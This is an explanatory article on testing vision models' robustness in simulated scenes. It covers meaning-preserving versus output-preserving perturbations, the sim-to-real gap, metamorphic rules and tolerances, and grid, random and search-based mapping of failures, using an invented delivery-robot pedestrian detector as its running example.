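# Robustness testing of vision models in simulation, and how far the results hold in the real world

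## Unchanged outputs, simulated images and the gap between simulation and reality

A vision model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in an image and returns a judgement about it, such as what it shows, where a pedestrian is standing or which way to steer. Robustness testing means changing the conditions behind the image, such as the weather or the camera's position, and checking whether the model's output stays the same. Much of this work uses images generated by simulation software, but the people who rely on the results usually want to know how the model will perform with a real camera on a street.

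### The model, the renderer and the running example

Vision models differ in what they output. A classifier returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Some driving models return a steering angle. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns text. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the minimum score for a box to count.

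The running example is an invented delivery robot that drives on pavements. Its pedestrian detector has a threshold of 0.5, so the robot brakes if a "pedestrian" box scores 0.5 or more and drives on if it scores less. All numbers for this robot are illustrative.

The threshold is part of the system under test, as is the network. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, ran an unmodified detector on real photographs of bad weather and tried to keep the share of missed objects under 20%. With one threshold for all weathers, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed less than 20% in every kind, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 spurious boxes per image.

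A renderer is the part of a simulator that draws the image. Mathematically, it is a function, and *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) shows it in its simplest form. The renderer takes an object's shape and a list of numbers, called scene parameters, and produces an image, which goes to a classifier. If the shape is fixed, the classifier's response depends only on the scene parameters. A perturbation is any controlled change to an image, or to the scene or camera that produces it.

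The robot's test varies two scene parameters. Fog density runs from 0 (clear air) to 100 (the simulator's thickest fog), and sun elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon in degrees. The rest of the scene is fixed, with one adult standing 12 metres ahead on a dry pavement. In clear air with the sun at 45°, the detector finds her with a score of 0.91.

Testers simulate such scenes rather than photograph them partly because the conditions of interest are rare. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that showing with statistical confidence that automated cars match human drivers on fatalities would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. Road tests also expose other people to the failures the testers hope to find. In a simulator, a tester can set up dense fog at sunrise with two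 numbers, repeat it at will and run many copies in parallel.

A simulator can also label its own images correctly. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Autonomous Mobile Robots Using 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) reports about one second per annotated image on an ordinary laptop, because the software computes the bounding box from the known positions of the object and the camera. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used the open-source driving simulator CARLA, derived its pedestrian boxes from a second camera view that labels every pixel. That method leaves out people hidden behind buildings, whereas CARLA's own box tool includes them unless the tester adds further processing. Testers therefore have to choose which objects count as present, even when the ground truth is exact. The ground truth is also exact only for the simulated world, and CARLA's catalogue then held just 50 pedestrian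 variants.

Simulation makes it possible to change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which photographs rarely allow. Outdoors, fog tends to come with flat light and a wet road, and any of these could cause a drop in detections. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) built a renderer with nine independent parameters for camera, lighting and background. They sampled 5,000 settings for each test object and used regression to estimate how much each parameter affected the outputs of 20 image classifiers. Camera distance had the largest average effect, and lighting had a smaller one. *SynDORBench* (2026) tests vision-language models with similar control over distance, lighting and viewpoint.

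### Whether the answer should have changed

Suppose the fog thickens from 0 to 40 and the detector still reports a pedestrian. Calling this result "robust" combines two separate facts. The perturbation was output-preserving, meaning that the model's answer stayed the same within a stated tolerance. It was also meaning-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stayed the same, because the pedestrian is still there. We can establish output preservation by running the model twice. To establish meaning preservation, we also need to know the correct answer, either from a person who looks at the images or from the simulator's record of the scene.

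*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls that authority an oracle. It defines a perturbation as "nuisance" if it leaves the oracle's decision unchanged and "semantic" if it changes that decision. There are four cases, depending on whether the oracle's decision changes and whether the model's output does.

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
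|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer stays the same** | Correct stability: fog thickens, and the detector still finds the pedestrian | Fragility: fog thickens, and the detector loses a pedestrian who is still there |
| **The correct answer changes** | Blindness: the pedestrian leaves the scene, and the detector still reports her | Correct sensitivity: the pedestrian leaves the scene, and the box disappears |

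The table assumes that the model's original output was correct. If a detector misses the woman both in clear air and in fog, its output is also unchanged, but that should not count as a pass.

The familiar worry about vision models is that their answers change when the meaning of an image does not. In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) searched a renderer's parameters for changes, mostly rotations of the object, that would make an image classifier fail. Their most damaging search method cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.6% to 48.5%, and its accuracy on buses from 96.9% to zero. Thirty people who looked at such images still named the object correctly 98% of the time.

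A model's failure to respond to a meaningful change is harder to notice, because the test log shows the unchanged output that the tester hoped for. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed images with completely different visible content for which a classifier returned identical probabilities across all 1,000 of its classes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a mathematical guarantee of stability does not prevent this failure. The researchers tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to keep giving the correct original label for 87% of test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered digits until people read them as different digits. The classifier's answer matched the human readers' on 60% of the images altered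 by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer. When models were more resistant to small perturbations, their answers differed from people's more often. The 2020 study used only small digit images, because no other vision task then had strongly robust models to study.

Current vision-language models seem nearly blind to the image on some ordinary questions. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and compared the model's next-word probabilities before and after. Across six models and three benchmarks, the probabilities barely changed on 40% to 97% of the samples. The image encoder's output still contained information about the blur. On 83 such samples, a simple classifier using that output could tell blurred from clean images with 72%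 to 79% accuracy, while the model's top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. However, an unchanged answer may still be correct, because blurring a red car removes the evidence for "red" without changing the car's color. On one benchmark, a model answered about 90% of its least sensitive samples correctly. The result shows that these answers do not depend on the relevant pixels, which is a reason to suspect blindness, but confirming it would take a test in which the true answer changes.

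Whether a perturbation preserves meaning also depends on which output is under test. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), snow that partly hides the road should leave the model's output within a set error margin, since the lane still runs the same way. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a change from sun to rain should make the car slow down. A test of speed that checked only for stability would wrongly pass a controller that held its speed constant through a downpour.

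For the robot, this exposes a hole in the plan. Fog and sun elevation never change whether a person is standing on the pavement, so every result lands in the top row of the table. The test can find fragility and has no way of finding blindness. If the detector were responding to a lamp post behind the woman, it might pass at every setting. The cheap remedy is to render each setting a second time with the woman removed and check that the box goes away. (Very thick fog raises a different problem: the simulator's record still contains a pedestrian when no human could see one in the image. The tester has to decide beforehand whether the scene or the visible image defines the correct answer.)

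### Semantic robustness as a formal property

Jain and colleagues put the idea of an unchanged output into a formula. Write $\theta$ for a list of scene parameters, $\Theta$ for the set of all such lists, $R$ for the renderer and $F$ for the model. The model is semantically robust at $\theta$ if

$$\forall \theta' \in \Theta,\ \forall x, x' \in X:\quad [\theta \approx_{\Theta} \theta' \,\wedge\, R(\theta)=x \,\wedge\, R(\theta')=x'] \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \approx F(x').$$

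In words, for any scene setting $\theta'$ close to $\theta$, the model's outputs on the two rendered images must also be close. The tester defines "close" for both settings and outputs. For settings, it usually means that the distance between the two lists of numbers is within a set maximum. For outputs, it can mean strict equality or a difference within a tolerance. In the robot's case, $\theta$ is the pair (fog density, sun elevation), and two outputs count as close if both scores fall on the same side of 0.5.

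The distance between scenes is hard to define, because a step of 10 in fog density may not be as large as a step of 10° in sun elevation. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such parameters are not homogeneous, and that it is unclear whether a single function can capture a suitable distance between scenes.

The definition covers only output preservation. It requires $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ to agree but not to be correct, so a detector that never reports a person satisfies it. To reach the top-left cell of the table, a tester also has to require that the output at $\theta$ is right and that every $\theta'$ in the neighbourhood preserves the meaning.

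Every image $x$ in the formula must be produced by $R$. Jain and colleagues allow $R$ to stand for camera capture as well as rendering, so the definition could extend to photographs, but a test in a simulator examines only rendered images. If the output of the robot's detector stays the same at all fog densities from 0 to 40 in such a test, the result applies to the detector and the renderer together, and doesn't yet show how the detector behaves on photographs of fog.

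Getting from one to the other takes an extra premise, and it is possible to write down what that premise must contain. Let $R_{\text{sim}}$ be the renderer and $R_{\text{cam}}$ the real camera, and suppose the simulated outputs at $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by at most $\tau$. Suppose also that at each of the two settings the output on the photograph differs from the output on the rendered image by at most $\delta$. Going from photograph to rendering, across to the other rendering and back to a photograph, the differences add up to at most

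$$\tau + 2\delta.$$

If the robot's simulated scores move by no more than 0.05, and rendering and photograph can disagree by 0.20 under each of the two conditions compared, the scores outdoors could differ by 0.45. The simulated test measures $\tau$ very precisely but does not measure $\delta$. Writing $R_{\text{cam}}$ as a function is also a simplification, since two photographs with the same fog density and sun elevation still differ in other ways.

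Galella and colleagues, who built MAPS, make the same distinction. They offer it for comparing what different models are sensitive to, and state that it is not intended to measure absolute robustness in deployment.

### Missed failures and false alarms

The quantity $\delta$ is one instance of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between what a simulation produces and its real counterpart. This difference can be in the images, the model's outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it the reality gap and distinguish it from robustness, which concerns stability under change and does not by itself establish any correspondence with reality.

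The gap can make a test result wrong in either direction. Suppose that at fog density 40 the detector scores a simulated woman 0.62, and the robot passes the test. On a real morning with matching fog, it scores a woman at the same distance 0.41, and the robot drives on. This is a missed failure, a test that passes in simulation but fails in reality. Suppose instead that the sun is at 5° and the renderer exaggerates the glare. The simulated score drops to 0.45 and the test fails, but with the real camera the detector scores 0.70. This is a false alarm, a test that fails in simulation but passes in reality. (Writers on detectors also use "false alarm" for a box around nothing, but here it always refers to a test result.) Lambertenghi and colleagues mean missed failures when they write of "false confidence", which they trace to a simulator that is more benign than the world. *Formal Scenario-Based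 Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a run that came close to a missed failure, with a safe minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation but only 1.94 metres on the track.

Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the test. For a team looking for bugs, false alarms are a serious nuisance because engineers spend their time chasing defects in the simulator. When an unchanged output is offered as evidence of safety, missed failures are much worse. The claim is then that the output holds throughout some range of conditions, and it depends entirely on the tests that passed. A false alarm makes that range look smaller than it is, whereas a missed failure makes the claim false under conditions in which the robot's owner now has written grounds for letting it drive.

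False failures are also easier to discover than missed ones. When a test fails, someone reruns it, perhaps taking the robot outside, and finds that the glare was an artefact. Testers have less reason to recheck a pass, so unless they deliberately repeat some of the passed tests in the real world, a missed failure may go unnoticed until the robot hits a pedestrian.

False alarms also matter. Testers can reduce missed failures by setting a stricter pass mark, for instance a simulated score of 0.7 when the deployed robot needs only 0.5. This correctly turns the foggy-morning pass into a fail, but it also fails settings that the real robot would have handled, and a strict enough mark would fail all of them. Lambertenghi and colleagues accept stricter criteria where false confidence has worse consequences than false alarms, but they want testers to report the resulting rise in false alarms.

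## Choosing the perturbations and the rule for an unchanged output

The robot's test plan lists two scene parameters, but the tester still has to choose the software that turns a setting such as "fog density 40" into an image. The tester also has to decide how far the detector's score may fall before its answer counts as changed, and either choice can create or hide failures.

### Producing the perturbed image

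Testers have five main ways to make the image, and each leaves a different part of it real.

| Method | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a photograph | The scene, the light and the camera | The added effect, such as blur or fog |
| Physics-based sensor model | The scene and the light, as one camera recorded them | A different camera, or the air in front of it |
| Full 3D scene | At most some scanned textures | The whole image |
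| Scene reconstructed from recordings | The look and layout of one particular place | The new viewpoint, and anything the tester adds or removes |
| Edit by a generative model | The layout of the source photograph, if the model keeps it | Potentially every pixel |

Filters are the cheapest. A brightness filter adds a constant to every pixel, a contrast filter multiplies every pixel by one, and a blur averages neighbouring pixels. The street and the camera noise are real, so a renderer's mistakes can't affect the result. The trouble is that a photograph does not record distance, and fog depends on it. In the standard physical model, the brightness of a pixel in fog is

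$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d}),$$

where $J$ is its brightness in clear air, $A$ the brightness of the fog itself, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. A filter without distances puts as much fog on the kerb at 2 metres as on the houses at 100.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) made the fog and rain in *DeepTest* by layering Photoshop filters over driving footage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected in *DeepRoad* that this fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and that the rain was just drawn lines, whereas real rain also wets the lens and blurs the view. They argued that a tester using such images can't tell whether a wrong output comes from a weak model or a bad test. Filters have since improved, and *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) simulates droplets that stick to the lens and slide across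 successive frames.

A physics-based sensor model also starts from a photograph, but calculates what a different camera would have recorded. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), an open-source package from Kitware, does this with pyBSM, a library that models how light passes through the air and the optics to the sensor. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists the quantities a tester can vary, including focal length, aperture, pixel spacing and the share of photons that the sensor converts into signal. Before buying a cheaper camera, a team can therefore check whether it would hurt the detector's performance. The weakness is that the photograph already contains one camera's blur and noise, and the software adds a second camera's on top. In NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), the developers acknowledge that effects applied one after another may not match effects that occur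 together. As of February 2026, they had verified that the algorithms were correct and reproducible, but were still collecting real degraded images for comparison. They advise against using the toolkit as the only source of validation.

In a full 3D scene, fog thickens with distance, shadows move with the sun, and the tester can remove a person along with their shadow. The drawback is that software generates every surface and all the image noise, so the images differ from real ones. A later section explains how to measure that difference.

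Neural rendering fits a 3D representation to recordings of a real street until its renderings match the recorded frames. 3D Gaussian splatting, mentioned earlier, is one such technique. Neural rendering works well for testing changes in camera position if the new viewpoint stays near the recorded path, but smears and floating specks appear further away. It is poorly suited to the robot's sun test because the reconstructed surfaces usually include the recorded light, so a street filmed at noon keeps its noon shadows.

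Generative models can redraw a photograph in another style or weather. For DeepRoad, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on sunny driving frames and YouTube videos of snow and heavy rain, without matched pairs of images. The network learned to encode both kinds of image in a shared form, from which one decoder draws a sunny version and another a snowy one. Judging by eye, the researchers found the results convincing and the shapes of roads and trees preserved. But the method does not guarantee that a small pedestrian remains in the redrawn image, and the tester cannot set the amount of snow. Newer diffusion models draw better weather, but the tester still has to check what else they changed.

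A 3D scene is the natural choice for the robot, since both of its parameters depend on geometry. The robot's developers should render the fog first and then pass the images through a model of its own camera, because real fog affects light before it reaches the lens.

### Comparing two outputs instead of checking a label

Nobody can state the one correct steering angle for ten thousand foggy frames. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for one by checking a relation between two outputs. Take a program that computes sines. A tester may not know the sine of 1.7, but does know that $\sin(\pi + x) = -\sin(x)$, so if the program's results for $1.7$ and $\pi + 1.7$ are not opposite numbers, it has a fault. In general, for a program $p$ and an input $i$, the relation is

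$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)),$$

where $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ the change that should follow in the output. Most robustness tests use the special case where $f_O$ changes nothing. The rule that a car should slow down in rain uses an $f_O$ that lowers the speed.

DeepTest brought this idea to driving models. Tian and colleagues tested three networks from a public self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Demanding identical steering angles before and after the perturbation would have produced a flood of spurious failures, since a car can safely steer a little differently. They therefore required

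$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}},$$

where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human driver's angle for image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ the model's angle on the perturbed image, and $\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$ the model's mean squared error on the original images. (This brings the human label back in, so it is not a purely metamorphic rule.) The number $\lambda$ sets the tolerance, and the results depend on it heavily. At $\lambda = 1$ the three models failed 6,133 times in rain. At $\lambda = 5$, the setting behind the published total, they failed 741 times, and at $\lambda = 10$ only 63 times. Failures in fog fell more slowly, from 9,018 to 2,801 over the same range.

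The setting of 5 is lenient. One of the networks, Chauffeur, had a mean squared error of 0.06 on a scale where 1 is the full steering angle of 25°. For Chauffeur, the rule allows an error of $\sqrt{5 \times 0.06} \approx 0.55$, or about 14°.

DeepRoad compared the model's two angles directly, with a tolerance in degrees. On the snowy images, Chauffeur had 4,839 inconsistencies at a tolerance of 10° and 653 at 40°. Another network, Autumn, had 5,279 inconsistencies in rain at every tolerance from 10° to 40°. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames, but a constant count looks more like a breakdown. Autumn first computes the motion between frames, and a generator that redraws each frame separately may have disrupted this step, though the study did not test that possibility.

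RichardWebster and Veenhuis use the same procedure in a recent tutorial, *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. They run a YOLOv11 detector on one aerial photograph and treat its detections (5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle) as the correct answer. They then add haze in 30 steps and score the agreement with those detections. Agreement is perfect at zero haze, which confirms that the pipeline works, and falls almost in a straight line to zero. Because it comes from one photograph, the curve does little more than illustrate the method. Treating the original detections as correct also means that if the detector missed a person in the clean photograph, finding that person in the haze would count against it. RichardWebster and Veenhuis attribute the continued detection of nearby objects to a depth map, but their printed code never passes one to the haze function,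 so the cause is probably something else, such as the objects' size.

### Tolerances for each kind of output

A classifier's output usually counts as unchanged if the top class stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish this rule from two stricter conditions, identical scores for all classes and identical activations in a chosen layer. Under the usual rule, the winning score can fall from 0.99 to 0.40 and the output still counts as unchanged, as long as no other class scores higher.

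For a steering model, the rule for an unchanged output is a limit, in degrees, on how much the steering angle may change. Testing a vision-language model requires a rule for when two sentences mean the same thing, and the simplest solution is to make the model choose from fixed options. If its answers involve random sampling, the tester should first ask the same question about the same unperturbed image several times to learn how much the answers vary.

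Detectors are harder, because the tester must first work out which box in one image corresponds to which in the other. The standard measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. A common requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5. If a box keeps its size but shifts sideways by a third of its width, its IoU with the original box is 0.5. For a woman half a metre wide, that shift is about 17 centimetres, which makes no difference to braking. Shifting the box down by a third of its height also gives an IoU of 0.5, but that error could matter a great deal if the robot estimates distance from the point where the box meets the pavement.

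Now take the score. In clear air the robot's detector gives the woman 0.91. The table shows what happens as the fog thickens, with three tolerances for the change in score. (All values are illustrative.)

| Fog density | Score | Change of up to 0.10 allowed | Up to 0.30 allowed | Up to 0.50 allowed | Does the robot brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| 40 | 0.62 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Yes |
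| 50 | 0.53 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| 60 | 0.44 | Fail | Fail | Pass | No |

The number of failures falls from three to none as the tolerance loosens, although the detector and the images are the same in every column. The loosest tolerance passes a setting in which the robot drives on towards a pedestrian, while the strictest fails two in which it would have braked. Neither tolerance is based on the robot's decision, which depends on whether the score reaches 0.5. A rule that uses this threshold gets all four rows right, but it doesn't show how close the score at density 50 is to 0.5, so the scores are worth reporting as well.

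The developers of NRTK advise testers to set such limits before running any tests, based on the consequences of a drop in performance. Their example is a 2% drop in detection accuracy, which may be harmless for counting vehicles but serious for identifying threats. A tester who sets the tolerance after seeing the table above can pick one that gives the number of failures they want.

The reference must also stay fixed. If the tester compares each fog setting with the previous one and allows a change of 0.10 each time, the score can fall from 0.91 to 0.41 in five steps without any step counting as a failure.

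### The 2025 benchmark of perturbations for driver assistance

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 types of perturbation in the literature and tested 32 of them with their PerturbationDrive library. They left out types that spoiled the driving scene, such as large rotations and mirror images, and one that took too long to compute for live simulation. They also left out generative edits, because one kind works only on images like those in its training set and another produced unrealistic textures and colours.

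They tested SegFormer, which assigns a class such as "road" or "vehicle" to every pixel, on computer-rendered street scenes. They also tested DAVE-2, which steers and controls speed, after training it to drive in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They applied each perturbation at five strengths, and DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each strength.

SegFormer's average IoU with the true pixel classes was 0.66 on unperturbed images. Scattered bright and dark pixels reduced it to 0.41 on average and to 0.21 at full strength, while changes in brightness and contrast had almost no effect. In Donkey Car, however, contrast changes cut DAVE-2's share of completed drives from 100% to 52%, and the scattered pixels caused no failures. With a snow filter, DAVE-2 completed 96% of its drives in Donkey Car but only 30% in Udacity. Lambertenghi and colleagues think this difference comes from how the two simulators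 model the car's movement. Black zigzag lines caused no failed drives in either simulator and barely affected SegFormer, although they conclude that all the perturbations exposed failures.

So the benchmark doesn't yield a shortlist that a tester could apply to any model, but it does usefully compare two kinds of fog on the same virtual street. SegFormer's IoU averaged 0.56 under the fog filter, with a low of 0.29 at full strength, and was 0.37 in the fog that the game engine rendered. Because the results vary this much, a claim that a model is robust to fog means little unless the report names the fog generator and the setting.

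The benchmark also covers retraining. After further training on perturbed images, SegFormer's IoU in rendered rain rose from 0.39 to 0.65, and DAVE-2 completed 57% of its drives in rendered fog instead of 14%. Training with crude filters therefore seems to help in more natural-looking weather, though that weather was still simulated. But both systems also improved in clear conditions, and the extra training used new scenes and roads. The study had no comparison model trained on the same scenes and roads without perturbations, so some of the gain may come simply from more data.

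### Whether the pedestrian is still visible

The simulator records that the woman is on the pavement and whether a van is in front of her, but usually not whether fog has hidden her.

The fog formula gives an estimate of the density at which the woman stops being visible. The difference in brightness between her and a wall just behind her shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. By meteorological convention, an observer loses sight of an object when its contrast falls to about 5%. Suppose her contrast in clear air is 60%, she stands 12 metres away, and each unit of the simulator's fog density adds 0.003 per metre to $\beta$. Then her contrast reaches 5% at a density of about 69. She is no longer visible at 80 but is still just visible at 60, so the failure in the last row of the table is a real one.

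If the tester ignores this and keeps using the simulator's record as the truth, a detector that reports nobody at density 80 will fail, though no change to the detector could fix that. A detector will pass if it still reports the woman, which is more worrying because it must be responding to something else. If the engineers then add these images to the training set with the label "pedestrian", they will train the detector to report people in blank fog. At density 80, the robot should slow down or stop because it cannot see, and that is a requirement for the whole robot. The tester should exclude such settings from the detector's test and list them separately, not count them as passes.

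The 5% convention describes human eyes, and cameras differ. In an image with 256 levels of brightness, 5% is about 13 levels. A renderer that adds no sensor noise preserves even a difference of one level, so a detector may find the woman in a rendered image when noise would hide her in a real one, and the test would then miss a failure. A direct check is to render the setting with and without her, including realistic noise. She is undetectable if the two images differ by no more than the noise does.

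Human review is the other safeguard. For their benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, then set the maximum just below that point. This is a sensible way to set a limit, but someone who has watched fog thicken over an image of a pedestrian, for example, already knows where to look. Reviewers who see only the final image, mixed in with images of empty pavements, give better evidence of whether the pedestrian is still visible.

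Testers should not use the tested model's own error to decide which perturbations are valid. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues counted failures under simple changes such as rotation only if the model's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. They had a good reason, since the correct steering angle after a 30° rotation is unknown. But the filter also removes any harmless change that the model consistently handles badly. Tian and colleagues checked the reported failures by hand too, and judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false.

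### Removing the pedestrian

The robot's test so far can't catch a detector that reports a pedestrian whatever the image contains. To catch one, the tester has to change the image so that the correct answer changes, and require the output to change too.

In *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) combined the usual rule for an unchanged output with a rule that requires the output to change. If they altered only the background, the model's output should stay within a set distance of the original, and if they removed only the object, the output should move by at least a set distance. More than 5.3% of correct answers across ten classifiers, and more than 8.5% across ten detectors, appeared to rest on something other than the object. The rate for individual models reached 29.1%. These rates may be somewhat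 too high or too low, because the researchers removed objects from photographs by painting over them, and a patch in the shape of a computer mouse can still look like a mouse. In a 3D scene, the tester avoids this problem by deleting the object before rendering.

Suppose the robot's developers do this at density 50, where the detector scored the woman 0.53 and passed. If the empty pavement scores 0.04, the pass counts. If it scores 0.51, the detector was responding to something else in the scene, perhaps the lamp post, and the pass doesn't show that it detected her. Removing her but leaving her shadow would show whether the shadow alone is enough for a pass.

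Inserting an object is also a useful perturbation. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into a photograph and requires all detections other than the new object's to stay the same. For example, adding a parked bicycle next to a woman should not make her bounding box disappear.

Research on excessive invariance suggests that even accurate models need these checks. Jacobsen and colleagues made the differing images with identical scores, described earlier, by building a classifier that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. Only some of those values, the class scores, determine the answer. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining values from another, ran the network in reverse, and got a picture that looked like the second image. They also found such images for an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by searching step by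 step. They attribute the problem to the usual training objective, which a network can meet by using only enough evidence to separate the classes. More data might not help. In a toy problem with two nested spheres, their classifier reached 100% accuracy, yet they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer.

Researchers built these images to fool a network, and a delivery robot won't meet them on the pavement. The more practical worry is that training for stability may make this kind of error more likely. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes were more vulnerable to it than classifiers without that training, and Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits a year later. Neither study shows that training a detector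 on simulated fog has the same effect. It might, though, because a detector can learn to keep its score steady in fog either by recognising faint pedestrians or by relying less on the pedestrian and more on the surrounding street. After each round of such training, the robot's developers should therefore repeat the test on the empty pavement, at the same fog densities and with the same threshold of 0.5.

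## Mapping the scene settings over which the output holds

Every row of the fog table had the sun at 45°, so the developers still don't know how the same fog affects the detector at sunrise. The robot's owner wants to know how the detector performs over a range of conditions, for example whether it finds the woman whenever the fog density is at most 40 and the sun is between 15° and 60° above the horizon. If it does in the simulator, that range is a stable region, a set of scene settings over which the output stays unchanged. The region contains infinitely many settings and the developers can run only some of them, so they need a way to infer the output for the rest.

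### Grids and random samples

The simplest way to map these settings is to test the model at each point on a grid. Fog densities from 0 to 65 and sun elevations from 0° to 60°, both in steps of 5, give 182 settings, which a simulator can render in minutes. Hamdi and Ghanem made finer maps in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They rendered 100 3D objects from all the way around, at elevations from −10° to 90°, in steps of about 3°, and recorded four image classifiers' scores for each view. This took about 4,000 images per object and 1.6 million classifier runs in total.

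A full grid with $N$ values for each of $n$ parameters has $N^n$ settings, so each added parameter multiplies the number of images by $N$. Hamdi and Ghanem used 180 viewing angles to plot the response to a turning teapot. At that resolution, eight parameters would need $180^8$ images, or about $1.1 \times 10^{18}$, and a simulator that rendered a thousand images a second would take 35 million years to produce them. A coarser grid needs fewer images but can miss abrupt changes between its points. In the teapot test, a small turn took the score of one classifier, InceptionV3, from 100% to almost zero.

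With random sampling, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of draws, not on the number of parameters varied. The tester must still decide how likely each setting should be. The robot's developers choose a mix that roughly matches the weather and hours in which the robot will work, so thin fog is common and thick fog is rare. They leave out fog densities above 69, where nobody could see the woman. They draw 1,000 settings from this mix, and the detector still detects her in 900 and misses her in 100. The estimated share of passes is 90%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000} \approx 0.0095$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%.

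The 90% pass rate depends as much on the chosen mix of scene settings as on the detector. If the developers had drawn every density from 0 to 69 equally often, more than a fifth of the draws would have been above 54, where the detector misses the woman even under a high sun, and it would have passed fewer than 80% of its tests. The average also doesn't show which settings produced the 100 failures, which the owner needs to know.

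### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, almost all randomly sampled settings are easy ones. If the detector fails in one setting out of 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 random draws contain no failure. A search instead uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones.

Jain and colleagues searched with a differentiable renderer, which calculates how each pixel changes as a scene parameter changes. The search can then use the gradient of the classifier's error to look for a small scene change that flips the answer. They also tried plain sampling for comparison, and it did surprisingly well. Their three searches cut the accuracy of the VGG-16 classifier to 48.5%, 52.9% and 65.7%, while random rotations of up to 43° either way cut it to 58.2%. Halton sampling, which spreads points more evenly than chance does, caused more errors over that range than any of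 the searches. On a second classifier, ResNet-50, one of the gradient searches caused the most errors. Rotation was the dominant parameter here, and when so few parameters matter, it is hard for a search to find more errors than well-spread samples do.

When there are many parameters, uniform random sampling can find few of a network's failures. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021), in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, used a face simulator to test networks that decide whether two images show the same person. They varied 62 parameters of face shape, skin texture and head position. Their search draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution and moves its centre towards the settings on which the network did worst, so it needs no access to the renderer's internals. With uniform random sampling, one network was right on 99.9% of 1,000 pairs. Of 100 runs of the search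 on the same network, 51 found a failure.

The 49% accuracy that Ruiz and colleagues report for the second result is the share of searches that found no failure, not the share of faces that the network recognises. The search found 51 failures in 12,587 tests, about four times the rate of random sampling, though random sampling's rate is based on a single failure and could easily be several times too high or too low. Search is the right tool for finding out whether failures exist and what they look like, but it can't estimate how common they are unless the tester corrects for how the search chose its settings.

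*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines the two purposes. The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at each untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. Some of the next tests go where the uncertainty is greatest, some to the predicted boundary between passes and failures, and some to predicted failures, chosen in proportion to how often the system would meet those settings in operation. The method then estimates the overall failure probability from the fitted model. Moss and colleagues applied it to a runway detector on simulated images, with the aircraft's glide slope angle and distance from the runway as parameters, and in 2023 the results were supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method suits the robot's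 two-parameter problem well, but its estimate can leave out a pocket of failures narrow enough to fall between the tests.

### Growing a box around a setting that works

Hamdi and Ghanem avoid the full grid by starting from one good setting and growing a box around it. They write the score as

$$f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)), \qquad 0 \le f(u) \le 1,$$

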